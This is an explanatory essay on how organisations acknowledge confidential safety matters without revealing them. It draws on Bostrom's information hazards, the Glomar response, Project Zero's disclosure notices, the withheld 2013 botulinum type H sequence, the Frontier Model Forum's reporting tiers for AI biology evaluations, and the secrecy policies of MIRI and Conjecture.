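# Credible non-disclosure: how organisations acknowledge a confidential AI safety matter without revealing it

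## What it means to acknowledge a safety matter without disclosing it

Credible non-disclosure means telling the public that a safety matter exists while keeping its content secret and giving outsiders some reason to believe the statement. Governments have long done this with weapons and intelligence work, and software security teams routinely do it with unpatched flaws. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now do it too, when they withhold a model or cut passages from a safety report.

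A secrecy claim is a public statement that something relevant to safety exists and that the speaker is withholding it for a stated reason. Listeners must decide how far to believe the claim without seeing the evidence. Some secrecy claims are true and protect people, but others are cover for an error, misconduct, weak evidence or a commercial motive. A company that has found a dangerous use for its model can issue the same press release as one that has found nothing but wants to look important.

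### Information hazards

The legitimate case for withholding information starts from the fact that true information can do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, supplied the usual term, "information hazard", and defined it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People who work on such risks often shorten the term to "infohazard". Bostrom left aside false information, which people can at least correct after it spreads, an option they don't have with an accurate recipe.

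Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and a demonstration that it is possible makes others likelier to try. An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one already in print. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary has to work out which are worth trying, so a public warning about one of them shortens the search. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, gives the poisoning of Tylenol capsules as an example in its research notes. The crime had long been feasible, but a run of cases followed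 the publicity.

An easy compromise with a data hazard is often to publish the finding and leave out the sequence. No such compromise is possible with an attention hazard, because the acknowledgement is itself the leak. Visible concealment can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. Bostrom recalls that the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher* in the 1980s, and the book, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller.

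Concealment probably backfires like that less often than the anecdotes suggest. Nonlinear's notes record the complaint that most coverage of the effect repeats the same ten or so examples, and that successful suppression leaves nothing to count. The risk of backfire is therefore a good reason to word an acknowledgement carefully, but only a fairly weak reason never to make one.

### Degrees of acknowledgement

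An organisation with a secret can say nothing, refuse to confirm or deny, admit that something exists, name its category and severity, show all of it to an outside reviewer, or publish it. The public learns more with each step, and an adversary usually does too, though not at the same rate.

An organisation's silence reveals nothing if it is routine. Some AI safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the company Conjecture, kept research secret by default. The drawback is that outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about, and outside experts cannot point out mistakes in work they have never heard of.

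A Glomar response is a refusal to confirm or deny that information exists, on the ground that either answer would reveal a secret. The name comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a supposed research ship about which the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi sought records from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1975. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) likened the agency's position to withholding a document containing only the word "yes" or "no". Lawyers now cite the case as authority for such refusals, as the ACLU of D.C. does in *Connell v. CIA*, a suit over alleged misuse of the Glomar response. But the judges reversed a decision in the CIA's favour and held that the agency first had to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible. The Carter administration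 abandoned the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977, according to the D.C. Circuit's later opinion in *Phillippi v. CIA*.

Declining to comment protects a secret only if the organisation also does so when it has nothing to hide. A developer that denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones has confirmed the true ones. If the developer declines consistently, the public learns nothing from it, so declining to comment is a poor way to warn people.

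Software security has a working example of the next degree, admitting only that something exists. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, it reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. Since July 29, 2025 it has also announced, within a week of each report, who received the report, which product it concerns, when the team filed it and when the 90-day deadline runs out. Willis (2025), who announced the policy for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list concerns Apple's macOS Frameworks and gives a report date of October 30, 2026 and a deadline of January 28, 2027, but no information about what the flaw would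 let an attacker do.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) liked the pressure that the notices put on vendors to fix flaws quickly. But he worried that a notice without any indication of severity could cause needless panic, and he noted that Google is not neutral, since it gains when customers lose confidence in a competitor's product. Willis had partly answered the worry about panic by arguing that by 2025 the mere existence of software flaws should surprise and alarm nobody. That seems right for operating systems. Everyone assumes that macOS has undiscovered flaws, so an attacker gains little from hearing of one more. It is much less true of an announcement that a laboratory has found a new and dangerous capability in an AI model, because the capability's existence may be most of the information, and Bostrom's idea hazard applies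 in full.

Naming a category and a severity ("a serious biological risk", say) addresses Schneier's first complaint, because governments and customers can then respond in proportion and specialists in the right field know that the matter concerns them. But it also gives adversaries a hint about where to look. In Bostrom's example, a society that focuses its public discussion on defence against viral attack signals that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. One remedy in Nonlinear's notes is to describe the danger a few levels more abstractly, since the argument for caution often still works there. However, a vague description is also the easiest kind to make up.

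An outside reviewer is a person or body independent of the claimant who sees the withheld material and reports publicly on it. The public gets the reviewer's opinion instead of the material, and only a few more people learn the secret, though any of them might leak it. The Phillippi judges considered a similar arrangement, in which the trial judge had privately read two sealed government affidavits. They accepted that a court might have to do this, but objected that nobody with an interest in disclosure is present to criticise what the judge reads. Their solution was to hold public argument first and then privately inspect whatever remained in dispute. The same order suits AI well, because a reviewer who already knows what critics doubt can investigate it, and is less likely to only check the company's own summary.

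Full publication lets anyone check the claim, but Nonlinear's notes stress that a public fact can hardly become secret again, while a secret can become public at any time. An organisation that is unsure should therefore disclose little at first and more later. Project Zero does this on a timetable. Under the policy in its FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), since revised, the team normally releases the details 30 days after users can install a fix.

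### Secrecy as cover

All of this takes the claimant's honesty for granted. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, start from the opposite assumption: AI developers control much of the evidence about their own risks and may have reasons to prevent, conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries and sort the harmful practices into four kinds:

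- Information generation: influencing which research happens and how.
- Information visibility: controlling what people inside and outside the firm get to see.
- Perceived credibility: shaping how far others trust the evidence of risk and how they interpret it.
- Information acknowledgement: avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

A secrecy claim most obviously concerns visibility, but a firm can also use one for the other three. A firm that never ran an awkward test has no results to withhold, but general confidentiality stops outsiders from noticing that the test is missing. Withheld evidence can sound stronger than it is. A firm can also acknowledge a remote, impressive danger while keeping quiet about an ordinary failure in a product people already use.

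Outsiders have few ways of finding out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that developers deliberately released most of the public information about their practices, whether by choice, by industry custom or under a legal requirement. Whistleblowers are the exception. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options include protection for people who report risks, risk assessment by outsiders and tighter limits on confidentiality. Tighter limits conflict directly with Bostrom's concern, because a rule that requires disclosure of evidence of misconduct may also expose a data hazard in the same file. Assessment by outsiders conflicts with it much less.

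The motive for cover need not be commercial. Nonlinear's notes quote a remark that people in biosecurity research are always tempted to point to particular risks to justify their existence. The compiler, Corey Wood, adds that the same could be true of AI safety.

A claim can deserve attention even without public proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. They cite tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based" policy delayed regulation. A company that controls the evidence is especially well placed to make such calls, because it can keep the evidence confidential and then point out that nobody has produced any.

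Blanket disbelief also harms honest claimants. Bostrom illustrates what he calls an information asymmetry hazard with the economists' example of used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for all of them, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if outsiders discount every secrecy claim equally, a developer with a real hazard gains little by admitting to it and may prefer silence, which would raise the share of bluffs among the claims people hear.

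### How far a claim should move a listener

The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study. There are 1,000 situations in which an organisation might announce a secret danger, and a real hazard exists in 20% of them. Organisations announce a danger in 90% of the cases with a real hazard and in 30% of those without one. An outside reviewer examines each claim and confirms 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

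| | Real hazard | No hazard | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The organisation makes a claim | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| The reviewer confirms the claim | 171 | 24 | 88% |

An organisation's unconfirmed claim that it has a confidential safety matter raises a listener's belief that the hazard is real from 20% to about 43%, because organisations with a real hazard make such claims three times as often as those without one. The listener still thinks the claim is more likely to be false than true, because real hazards are much less common to begin with. If the reviewer confirms the claim, belief rises to about 88%, because confirmation is 9.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If the reviewer declines to confirm it, belief falls to 4%.

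How far a claim should be believed depends almost entirely on the empty cases, in which the organisation has no real hazard. If every organisation with a real hazard spoke up, instead of 90% of them, belief after a bare claim would rise only from 43% to 45%. If a reviewer confirmed 80% of false claims, belief after confirmation would be about 47%, hardly better than with no review. A reviewer earns trust by being able to reject claims publicly and by seeing enough of the material to know which ones to reject.

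On the same figures, organisations stay quiet in 20 of the real cases and 560 of the empty ones, so a listener who hears nothing should put the chance of a hazard at about 3%. That estimate is reassuring if developers do speak up in nine out of ten real cases, and badly misleading if they do not. If an organisation gives a Glomar response in every case, the listener's estimate stays at 20%.

A claim is also more credible when making it is costly, because the cost deters false claims. Suppose an organisation must shelve a profitable product to make its claim, and perhaps 80% of those with a real hazard would still do so, but only 5% of those without one. Belief that the hazard is real would then be 80% after the claim, even without a reviewer. This works only if the cost deters organisations without a hazard more than those with one. If it halved both rates, from 90% and 30% to 45% and 15%,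 belief would stay at 43%. Shelving a product usually does deter false claims more, since a company with a dangerous model also avoids the harm and lawsuits that a release might bring, while a company with a harmless one only loses sales. Delaying a product that was not ready anyway costs either company little, so it should not make the claim more believable.

A promise to disclose later discourages organisations from inventing dangers, because those that do will have nothing to show on the day. If the promise cuts the rate of empty claims from 30% to 10%, listeners' belief in a claim rises to 69% before anything is published. This requires a date fixed in advance, as Project Zero's deadlines are. Outsiders also need some assurance that the document they eventually read is the one the organisation had when it made the claim. A hash commitment (a short published value computed from the secret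 document) can provide this. Each disclosure that arrives on time also lets listeners replace guesses such as 90% and 30% with a count of how often that organisation's earlier claims turned out to be true.

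## A toxin sequence withheld in 2013, and reporting tiers for AI biology tests

In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health announced that they had found the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years and were withholding its genetic sequence. They feared that someone might use the sequence to make the toxin before an effective antitoxin was available. Other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria that produce the toxin and found that an antitoxin already in the national stockpile worked. The claim that no existing antitoxin worked seems to have been sincere, but it was wrong, and for at least two years the government scientists best placed to notice the error could not check it.

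### The announcement

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and governments have long regarded it as a possible weapon. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which contain antibodies that neutralise the toxin. Before 2013, scientists knew of seven types of the toxin, A to G, and the United States stockpiled antitoxins against them.

The new toxin came from a baby with botulism. In *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum That Produces Type B and Type H Botulinum Toxins*, Barash and Arnon (2013) named it type H and reported that, in tests on mice, it resisted all seven antitoxins supplied by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a combined antitoxin from the US Army. In a companion paper, *Molecular characterization of a novel botulinum neurotoxin type H gene*, Dover, Barash and colleagues (2014) reported that the toxin's gene differed substantially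 from the seven known ones.

Both papers went online in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* on October 7, 2013. The journal's editors normally require authors to put gene sequences in a public database, but made an exception at the request of Stephen Arnon, who led the work. According to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* (2013), a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, the plan was to publish the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin.

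The team therefore disclosed the finding, its category and its severity, and withheld only the data hazard, the toxin's sequence. But the announcement created an attention hazard, because adversaries could learn from it that there was a toxin the stockpile supposedly could not treat. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier asked why the team had not waited for the antitoxin and published everything together. Gilberto Chavez of the California department replied, in Scientific American's *Researchers Keep Mum on Botulism Discovery* (2013), that even partial publication would help with diagnosis and treatment. Fouchier doubted it, because laboratories elsewhere could not use the papers to recognise the new strain.

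One of the journal's peer reviewers had made a similar objection. The reviewer agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but thought the paper had little value for medicine or biodefence without it, and advised the team to wait a year or two and publish in full.

### Who knew and who could check

Readers in 2013 had some reason to think the government had examined the claim, because the journal's editorial stated that a committee from several federal agencies had reviewed and approved the submission of the manuscripts. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected this on behalf of the US health department. Officials had talked to Arnon about his work, but they had never received the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

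The California department had also told the media that federal agencies had asked it to withhold the sequence. Its director retracted that claim in April 2014 and apologised. Arnon had already written to the journal's editors that a newspaper quotation attributing such a recommendation to the government was "bogus". The apparent endorsement by an outside reviewer, which should have raised a listener's confidence more than anything else in the announcement, therefore came from people who had not read the papers.

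The officials had instead asked for the bacterial strain. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), based partly on emails it obtained under California's public records law, describes a meeting on May 29, 2012 between Arnon and several federal agencies. Leonard Smith, an Army scientist who was there, recalled that everyone from the government asked for the strain so that they could test existing treatments against it. Arnon was very reluctant. In September 2012 Michael Kurilla of the National Institutes of Health wrote to him that he had run out of ways to pursue the matter, and that without a live strain he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC, which had first asked in 2011, received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

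University laboratories could not get the sequence either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for it repeatedly, and says that Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel would have settled for part of the sequence, which he thought would have improved diagnosis worldwide.

Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied the toxin for 30 years, complained to the journal. The strain also produced a larger amount of a known toxin, type B, which made it hard to tell which toxin was killing the mice. Johnson also wrote in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) that it was unclear whether the team had confirmed that its antitoxins worked properly. He suspected that type H was a hybrid of types A and F. The California department declined to reply. The editors answered that they had never meant to keep reputable scientists from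 the data and had expected the team to share it.

### What the CDC found

By December 2014, less than a year after receiving the strain, the CDC had found that antibodies against type A toxin could neutralise the new one. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), the CDC's Robert Tauxe compared the toxin to the scissors on a pocket knife. The scissors do the damage, but the immune system recognises the handle. The new toxin had scissors like those of type F and a handle very similar to type A's.

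The full study, by Susan Maslanka of the CDC and colleagues there and at the University of Wisconsin, appeared online in June 2015 and in print in 2016. CIDRAP reported in 2015 that the team had tested the toxin in mice and nerve cells. The licensed US antitoxin, which covers all seven toxin types, worked in both. Maslanka and her colleagues classed the toxin as a variant of type A with a hybrid structure, much as Johnson had suspected.

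Maslanka guessed that the results conflicted because the Army antitoxin used in the California tests, an older product that the military had never licensed, had become less potent. If so, the error came from a test material that nobody had any reason to keep secret. Johnson had raised this possibility from the published methods alone, but he could not confirm or rule it out without the strain or the sequence.

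Arnon's side did not concede everything. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin Type H* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016), which Arnon co-wrote, kept the name type H and reported that existing antitoxins work only at high doses relative to the toxin. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* (2018), also describes them as much less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones. The California team had probably measured something real. But reduced efficiency is far less alarming than the claim that no existing antitoxin works, and only that stronger claim could justify withholding the sequence until someone had developed a new antitoxin.

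Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, after consulting the CDC about its early results. In a sense, California's condition for ending the secrecy had been met from the start, because the antitoxin was already in the stockpile. But outsiders needed either the strain or the sequence to discover that. Johnson told NPR that with the genetic material, his laboratory could have made the toxin and studied it definitively.

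### Reasonable caution and slow correction

The California researchers had good reasons for caution. Every existing antitoxin they tried had failed. A new one they raised in rabbits protected mice, but CIDRAP reported that its potency was fairly low. If the existing antitoxins really had been useless, a public sequence could have helped someone make a poison for which doctors had no treatment ready. The researchers consulted the government before publishing and meant the secrecy to be temporary. Arnon told the journal's editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, so his department might not be able to keep it secret. He also worried about hackers, and said his team had kept the sequence off its computers' hard drives. These precautions suggest that the concern was sincere. The department later explained that it rarely dealt with discoveries of national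 security significance and, seeing no immediate threat, had chosen to go slowly.

Those reasons support keeping the sequence out of a journal, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the strain from the CDC, which had supplied the antitoxins for the original tests and would help treat the victims of any attack. Had the CDC received the strain when it first asked, in 2011, and worked as fast as it did in 2014, it would have finished by the end of 2012, months before the California team submitted its paper in May 2013. The correction could have come before the announcement, and the journal might never have had to decide about the sequence.

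In December 2013, Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the government's biosecurity advisory board, wrote an editorial with five other editors and scientists, *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013). They praised the journal and the researchers for responsible conduct, but asked who would get access to the sequence, how other scientists would confirm the work, and whether the secrecy had an end date. In 2015, when the CDC's results were available, Keim still approved of the redaction. But he said the strain should have gone to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially under a legal agreement. He suggested that in future a third party without a conflict of interest could hold such data, or a clause could force its release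 after a set time.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reached a similar view. They saw type H more as a potential terror weapon than as a potential global catastrophe, and thought the benefit of faster risk assessment may have justified at least limited disclosure. They also noted that the secrecy, which was imposed because no treatment existed, limited how many groups could work on one.

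The claims with no real hazard behind them in section one's illustrative table include honest mistakes as well as bluffs, as type H shows. Sincerity, even when backed by burdensome precautions, is little evidence that a laboratory's antitoxin was potent enough for the test.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

An earlier dispute had gone wrong in a different way. In 2011, teams led by Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka submitted papers on laboratory changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, examined both papers and recommended removing the details of the mutations. Unlike the officials in the type H case, the board's members knew what they were asking the teams to withhold.

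The board did not intend to withhold the details from people with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, a study of the controversy. But nobody had a way to deliver them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* explains that American policy since 1985 had offered a choice between open publication and formal classification. Classification was impractical for work already done in unclassified laboratories. After several months the board learned that export controls, among other factors, also required the authors to publish everything or nothing.

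In March 2012 the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It did so partly because of the missing channel and partly because the researchers had briefed the board and clarified their manuscripts. Still, a redaction plan is unlikely to last if it has no way to get the withheld details to legitimate users.

In the type H case a channel did exist, at least for the strain. Federal rules on dangerous agents allow vetted laboratories to receive such material, and Keim noted that other researchers eventually got the strain that way. But nothing obliged the California department to send it.

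### Three tiers for AI biology tests

AI developers face the same choice when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. These tests can be benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming exercises (attempts to draw out harmful answers), or uplift studies (measurements of how much a model improves people's performance at a task). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sets out what to do with the results in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). It drew the guidelines from discussions with experts and its member firms.

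| Tier | Who receives the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; analysis methodology\*; key high-level findings\*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; model enhancements\* |
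| 3. Private disclosure | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the risk, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

Eight of the 18 items in the Forum's list have an asterisk, which means that the right tier may depend on what the test finds. For instance, an evaluator would normally publish its main findings, but not a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat. The asterisk does not mark an item as sensitive in itself, and private datasets have none although they belong to the most restricted tier.

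The Forum advises keeping the gravest fully specified threat models, which are detailed accounts of how someone might cause harm, mostly private even within trusted networks. Model enhancements are techniques, such as extra training or added tools, that testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Many of the experts wanted these made public, because a weak result may only mean the testers did not try very hard, but the Forum found too little agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggests evaluators might instead publish a rough measure of effort, such as the hours spent.

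By default, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. But the guidelines can conflict on whether to name a tested model. In one passage, the Forum favours naming a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help with any problem. In another, it advises against naming the model if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. An evaluator who finds such a weakness in a public model could cite the guidelines either to name the model or to withhold its name.

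### The tiers applied to type H

The California team's public papers might have looked much the same under equivalent rules, perhaps with more on the limits of the antitoxin tests. The Forum wants public reports to state their limitations and explain their analysis well enough for others to assess it critically. That would have helped Johnson, whose best objection concerned the test materials.

He would still have needed the strain, or the sequence to make the toxin from. The sequence resembles the Forum's "specific model vulnerabilities", which belong in the private tier. The CDC would qualify for that tier as a relevant government agency, but Johnson and Rummel probably would not. If the sequence belonged in the middle tier, Johnson and Rummel could qualify as trusted researchers, but only if the holder trusted them. Arnon had that discretion in 2013 and used it to refuse.

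The larger problem is that the tiers define who may receive information but don't require anyone to send it. The CDC was already an appropriate recipient, but it needed a right to the strain, or at least a date by which California had to hand it over. The Forum does suggest sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. A 12-month limit would have improved on California's condition, which depended on an antitoxin that few people could work on. But the Forum only suggests this, and only for one item in the list.

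The tiers also cover information from a test but not access to the model, and the model is the closer equivalent of the strain. This matters little when the model is public, because an independent laboratory can run its own tests without the developer's help. If the model is unreleased, or is a version without its safeguards, outsiders must ask the developer for access, as they had to ask Arnon for the strain.

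Some of the Forum's experts would require more openness when a developer says that its model lacks a dangerous capability, because such a report contains less sensitive information and outsiders should be able to examine a claim of safety. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful detail private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. This makes some sense, since false reassurance about a biological weapon could be far worse than a false alarm. But type H was a false alarm, and under these rules an alarming claim would come with the least evidence, which would make it easier for a developer to exaggerate its model's capabilities.

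Under the tiers, an independent laboratory could therefore have checked the 2013 claim only with the California department's consent. A better arrangement would be to name the laboratory before publication, give it the strain (or the model) by a fixed date, and leave it free to publish its verdict. The verdict need not be hazardous; for example, the CDC could have corrected the record by announcing that the stockpiled antitoxin worked, without releasing any of the sequence.

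## Research kept secret by default at MIRI and Conjecture

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and the company Conjecture made secrecy the default for work whose dangers nobody yet knew. The California toxin researchers, by contrast, withheld one gene sequence and could say what harm they feared from it. Both organisations study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and both worried that their insights would also help others build more powerful AI sooner. They published their secrecy rules, so outsiders could assess the rules but not the research. At MIRI, the main secret project ran for about three years before its leaders announced that it had largely failed.

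### MIRI's policy of 2018

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". He explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. He described no formal procedure for making that decision. A defender of the policy later wrote online that MIRI should publish a project without any bureaucracy if all the researchers on it thought it should obviously be public.

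Computer scientists routinely post their papers online before peer review. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences.

MIRI did disclose the general aim of the new work. Its researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation (adjusting a system until it does a task well) that would be easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell. Soares said MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon.

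Soares's main safety argument was that nobody can tell in advance which ideas about alignment will also make AI more capable. He illustrated both possibilities with examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes results more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that do. If MIRI's insights resembled probability theory, publishing them might speed up the technology MIRI feared. Finding out could take years, so Soares favoured delay, potentially a very long one.

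He also argued that secrecy let researchers think more freely. Some of them had been avoiding ideas whose implications they had not yet examined. They reported that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before publication. The evidence for this benefit is fairly weak, since it comes from reports by people who already believed in the danger. MIRI was already cautious before the policy, and had reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, even though the method had no practical engineering use.

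Only two of the five reasons in Soares's summary concern dangerous information. The others are that MIRI was in a hurry, that half-formed ideas would be little use to outsiders, and that researchers would progress faster if they didn't have to write up their work or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Even if these are good reasons not to spend months on a paper, they are poor reasons to keep existing notes from an interested expert. Having to justify an intuition to sceptics is also one of the main ways researchers discover that it is wrong.

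### What donors could judge

Soares acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and would reduce the scientific feedback it got. He also expected more trouble raising money, because donors could see less of the work they were paying for. He thought MIRI could bear this now that funding was less scarce. Four days after his post, MIRI opened its annual fundraiser. It raised $946,981 from 345 donors, according to MIRI (2018), well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million.

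These donors could read the research MIRI had published before the policy and the results it still chose to release. But MIRI warned that its public work was generally unrepresentative, so the released results revealed little about the rest. For the secret work, donors had only the leaders' assessments. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results, and sought another $1 million.

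A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research that had most excited him had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved to new experiments.

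MIRI deserves credit for admitting this plainly. It also held no formal fundraiser that winter, explaining that it already had strong support and would make its case to donors when its plans were firmer. By then it depended much less on small donors. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received in 2020. A funder that large can ask for a private briefing, which someone who gives a few hundred dollars can hardly expect.

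The failure does not prove that the secrecy was a mistake. Soares had called the project "blue sky" research, and most attempts of that kind fail whether or not anyone publishes them. Outside critics might have found the problem sooner, but only if they had been able to read the theory. The 2020 announcement did not explain the theory either, so other researchers learned that one alternative to gradient descent had disappointed its inventors but not where it went wrong, and they could easily repeat the error.

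Outsiders could not tell whether MIRI had no good research or was hiding its best research, so it was reasonable to worry about both. In one online argument about the policy, a defender of MIRI was amused that a critic had both worries.

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI's work was not outreach, but by 2024 MIRI had turned to policy and public communication. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical research had the skills for it. Someone at MIRI later conceded that the organisation had not explained its research very well, partly because explaining is hard and partly because it had deliberately kept the work secret.

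### Conjecture's procedure

Conjecture turned a similar default into a written procedure, its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. It expressly excludes facts that would merely damage the company's reputation. This limit is valuable because nobody at Conjecture can properly cite the policy to hide an embarrassment, but outsiders cannot check whether staff respect the limit.

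The policy could also have a commercial motive. Conjecture's first examples of dangerous information are code and techniques that train AI models faster, which most AI companies would keep from competitors anyway. One outside assessment estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff were developing products. Such a company gives up little by keeping its training methods secret, so the secrecy is weak evidence that the methods are dangerous.

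Conjecture divides secrets among small groups because large groups are more likely to leak. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% it is 4%. Conjecture therefore restricts access project by project. Restricting each idea separately would be more precise, but staff would have far more secrets to keep track of.

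| Level | Who may know | What the company records | What it takes to open the project further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific individuals, including the infohazard coordinator | Each person's name, and any facts they may share more widely | Agreement of every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Specific groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | The groups' names, and any facts that others may know | Agreement of every project member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
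| Public | Anyone | No access list | Nothing further; the company assumes that publication is permanent |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, is the coordinator and has access to every secret and private project. When a project begins, he and its leader discuss what it covers, who already knows about it, who should know and what level of secrecy it needs. Anyone can ask to make a project secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Any project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret.

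To bring another person into a secret, a member first talks to the project's leader and then gives the other members a chance to object. Leahy settles any disagreement and can veto a newcomer everyone else accepts. Members normally share information aloud and avoid writing it down. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior managers. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional, but if he is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides.

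This gives one person a great deal of power. Conjecture relies on his reputation, and on everyone who knows the secret being able to see how he handled the case. It also involves trusted outsiders, but mainly when a project's members already want to publish. They can stop a publication, but they have no role in deciding whether the project should have been secret. The four people Conjecture was considering for the role (Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth) were all alignment researchers who had given feedback on the policy. They might well have noticed a dangerous paper, but they were not the people most likely to object to needless secrecy.

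### What staff may say

A member of a secret project may say that they work on one, but nothing more. Conjecture would prefer that people who do not need to know cannot tell how many secret projects exist. If a researcher from another organisation asks what the company is working on, staff can describe the public projects and add that there are others they do not discuss. They may say this even if they are not on a secret project. As with a Glomar response, the answer protects people with a secret only if people without one give it too.

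Conjecture also asks its staff to practise "meta-honesty", which means being honest that they are hiding something. They need not volunteer this, but if someone asks directly, they should admit that they are following a policy of hiding certain information and explain why the policy exists.

Conjecture's advice accompanying the policy seems to conflict with it. The advice recommends that staff usually "avoid implying the existence of infohazards" and talk about other work instead, although a direct refusal is sometimes better. The two instructions are compatible if staff change the subject only until someone asks them outright. Staff would then give an honest answer when asked, but a listener who doesn't know what to ask may still believe that the public projects are the only ones. Publishing the policy helps because anyone who has read it knows what to ask.

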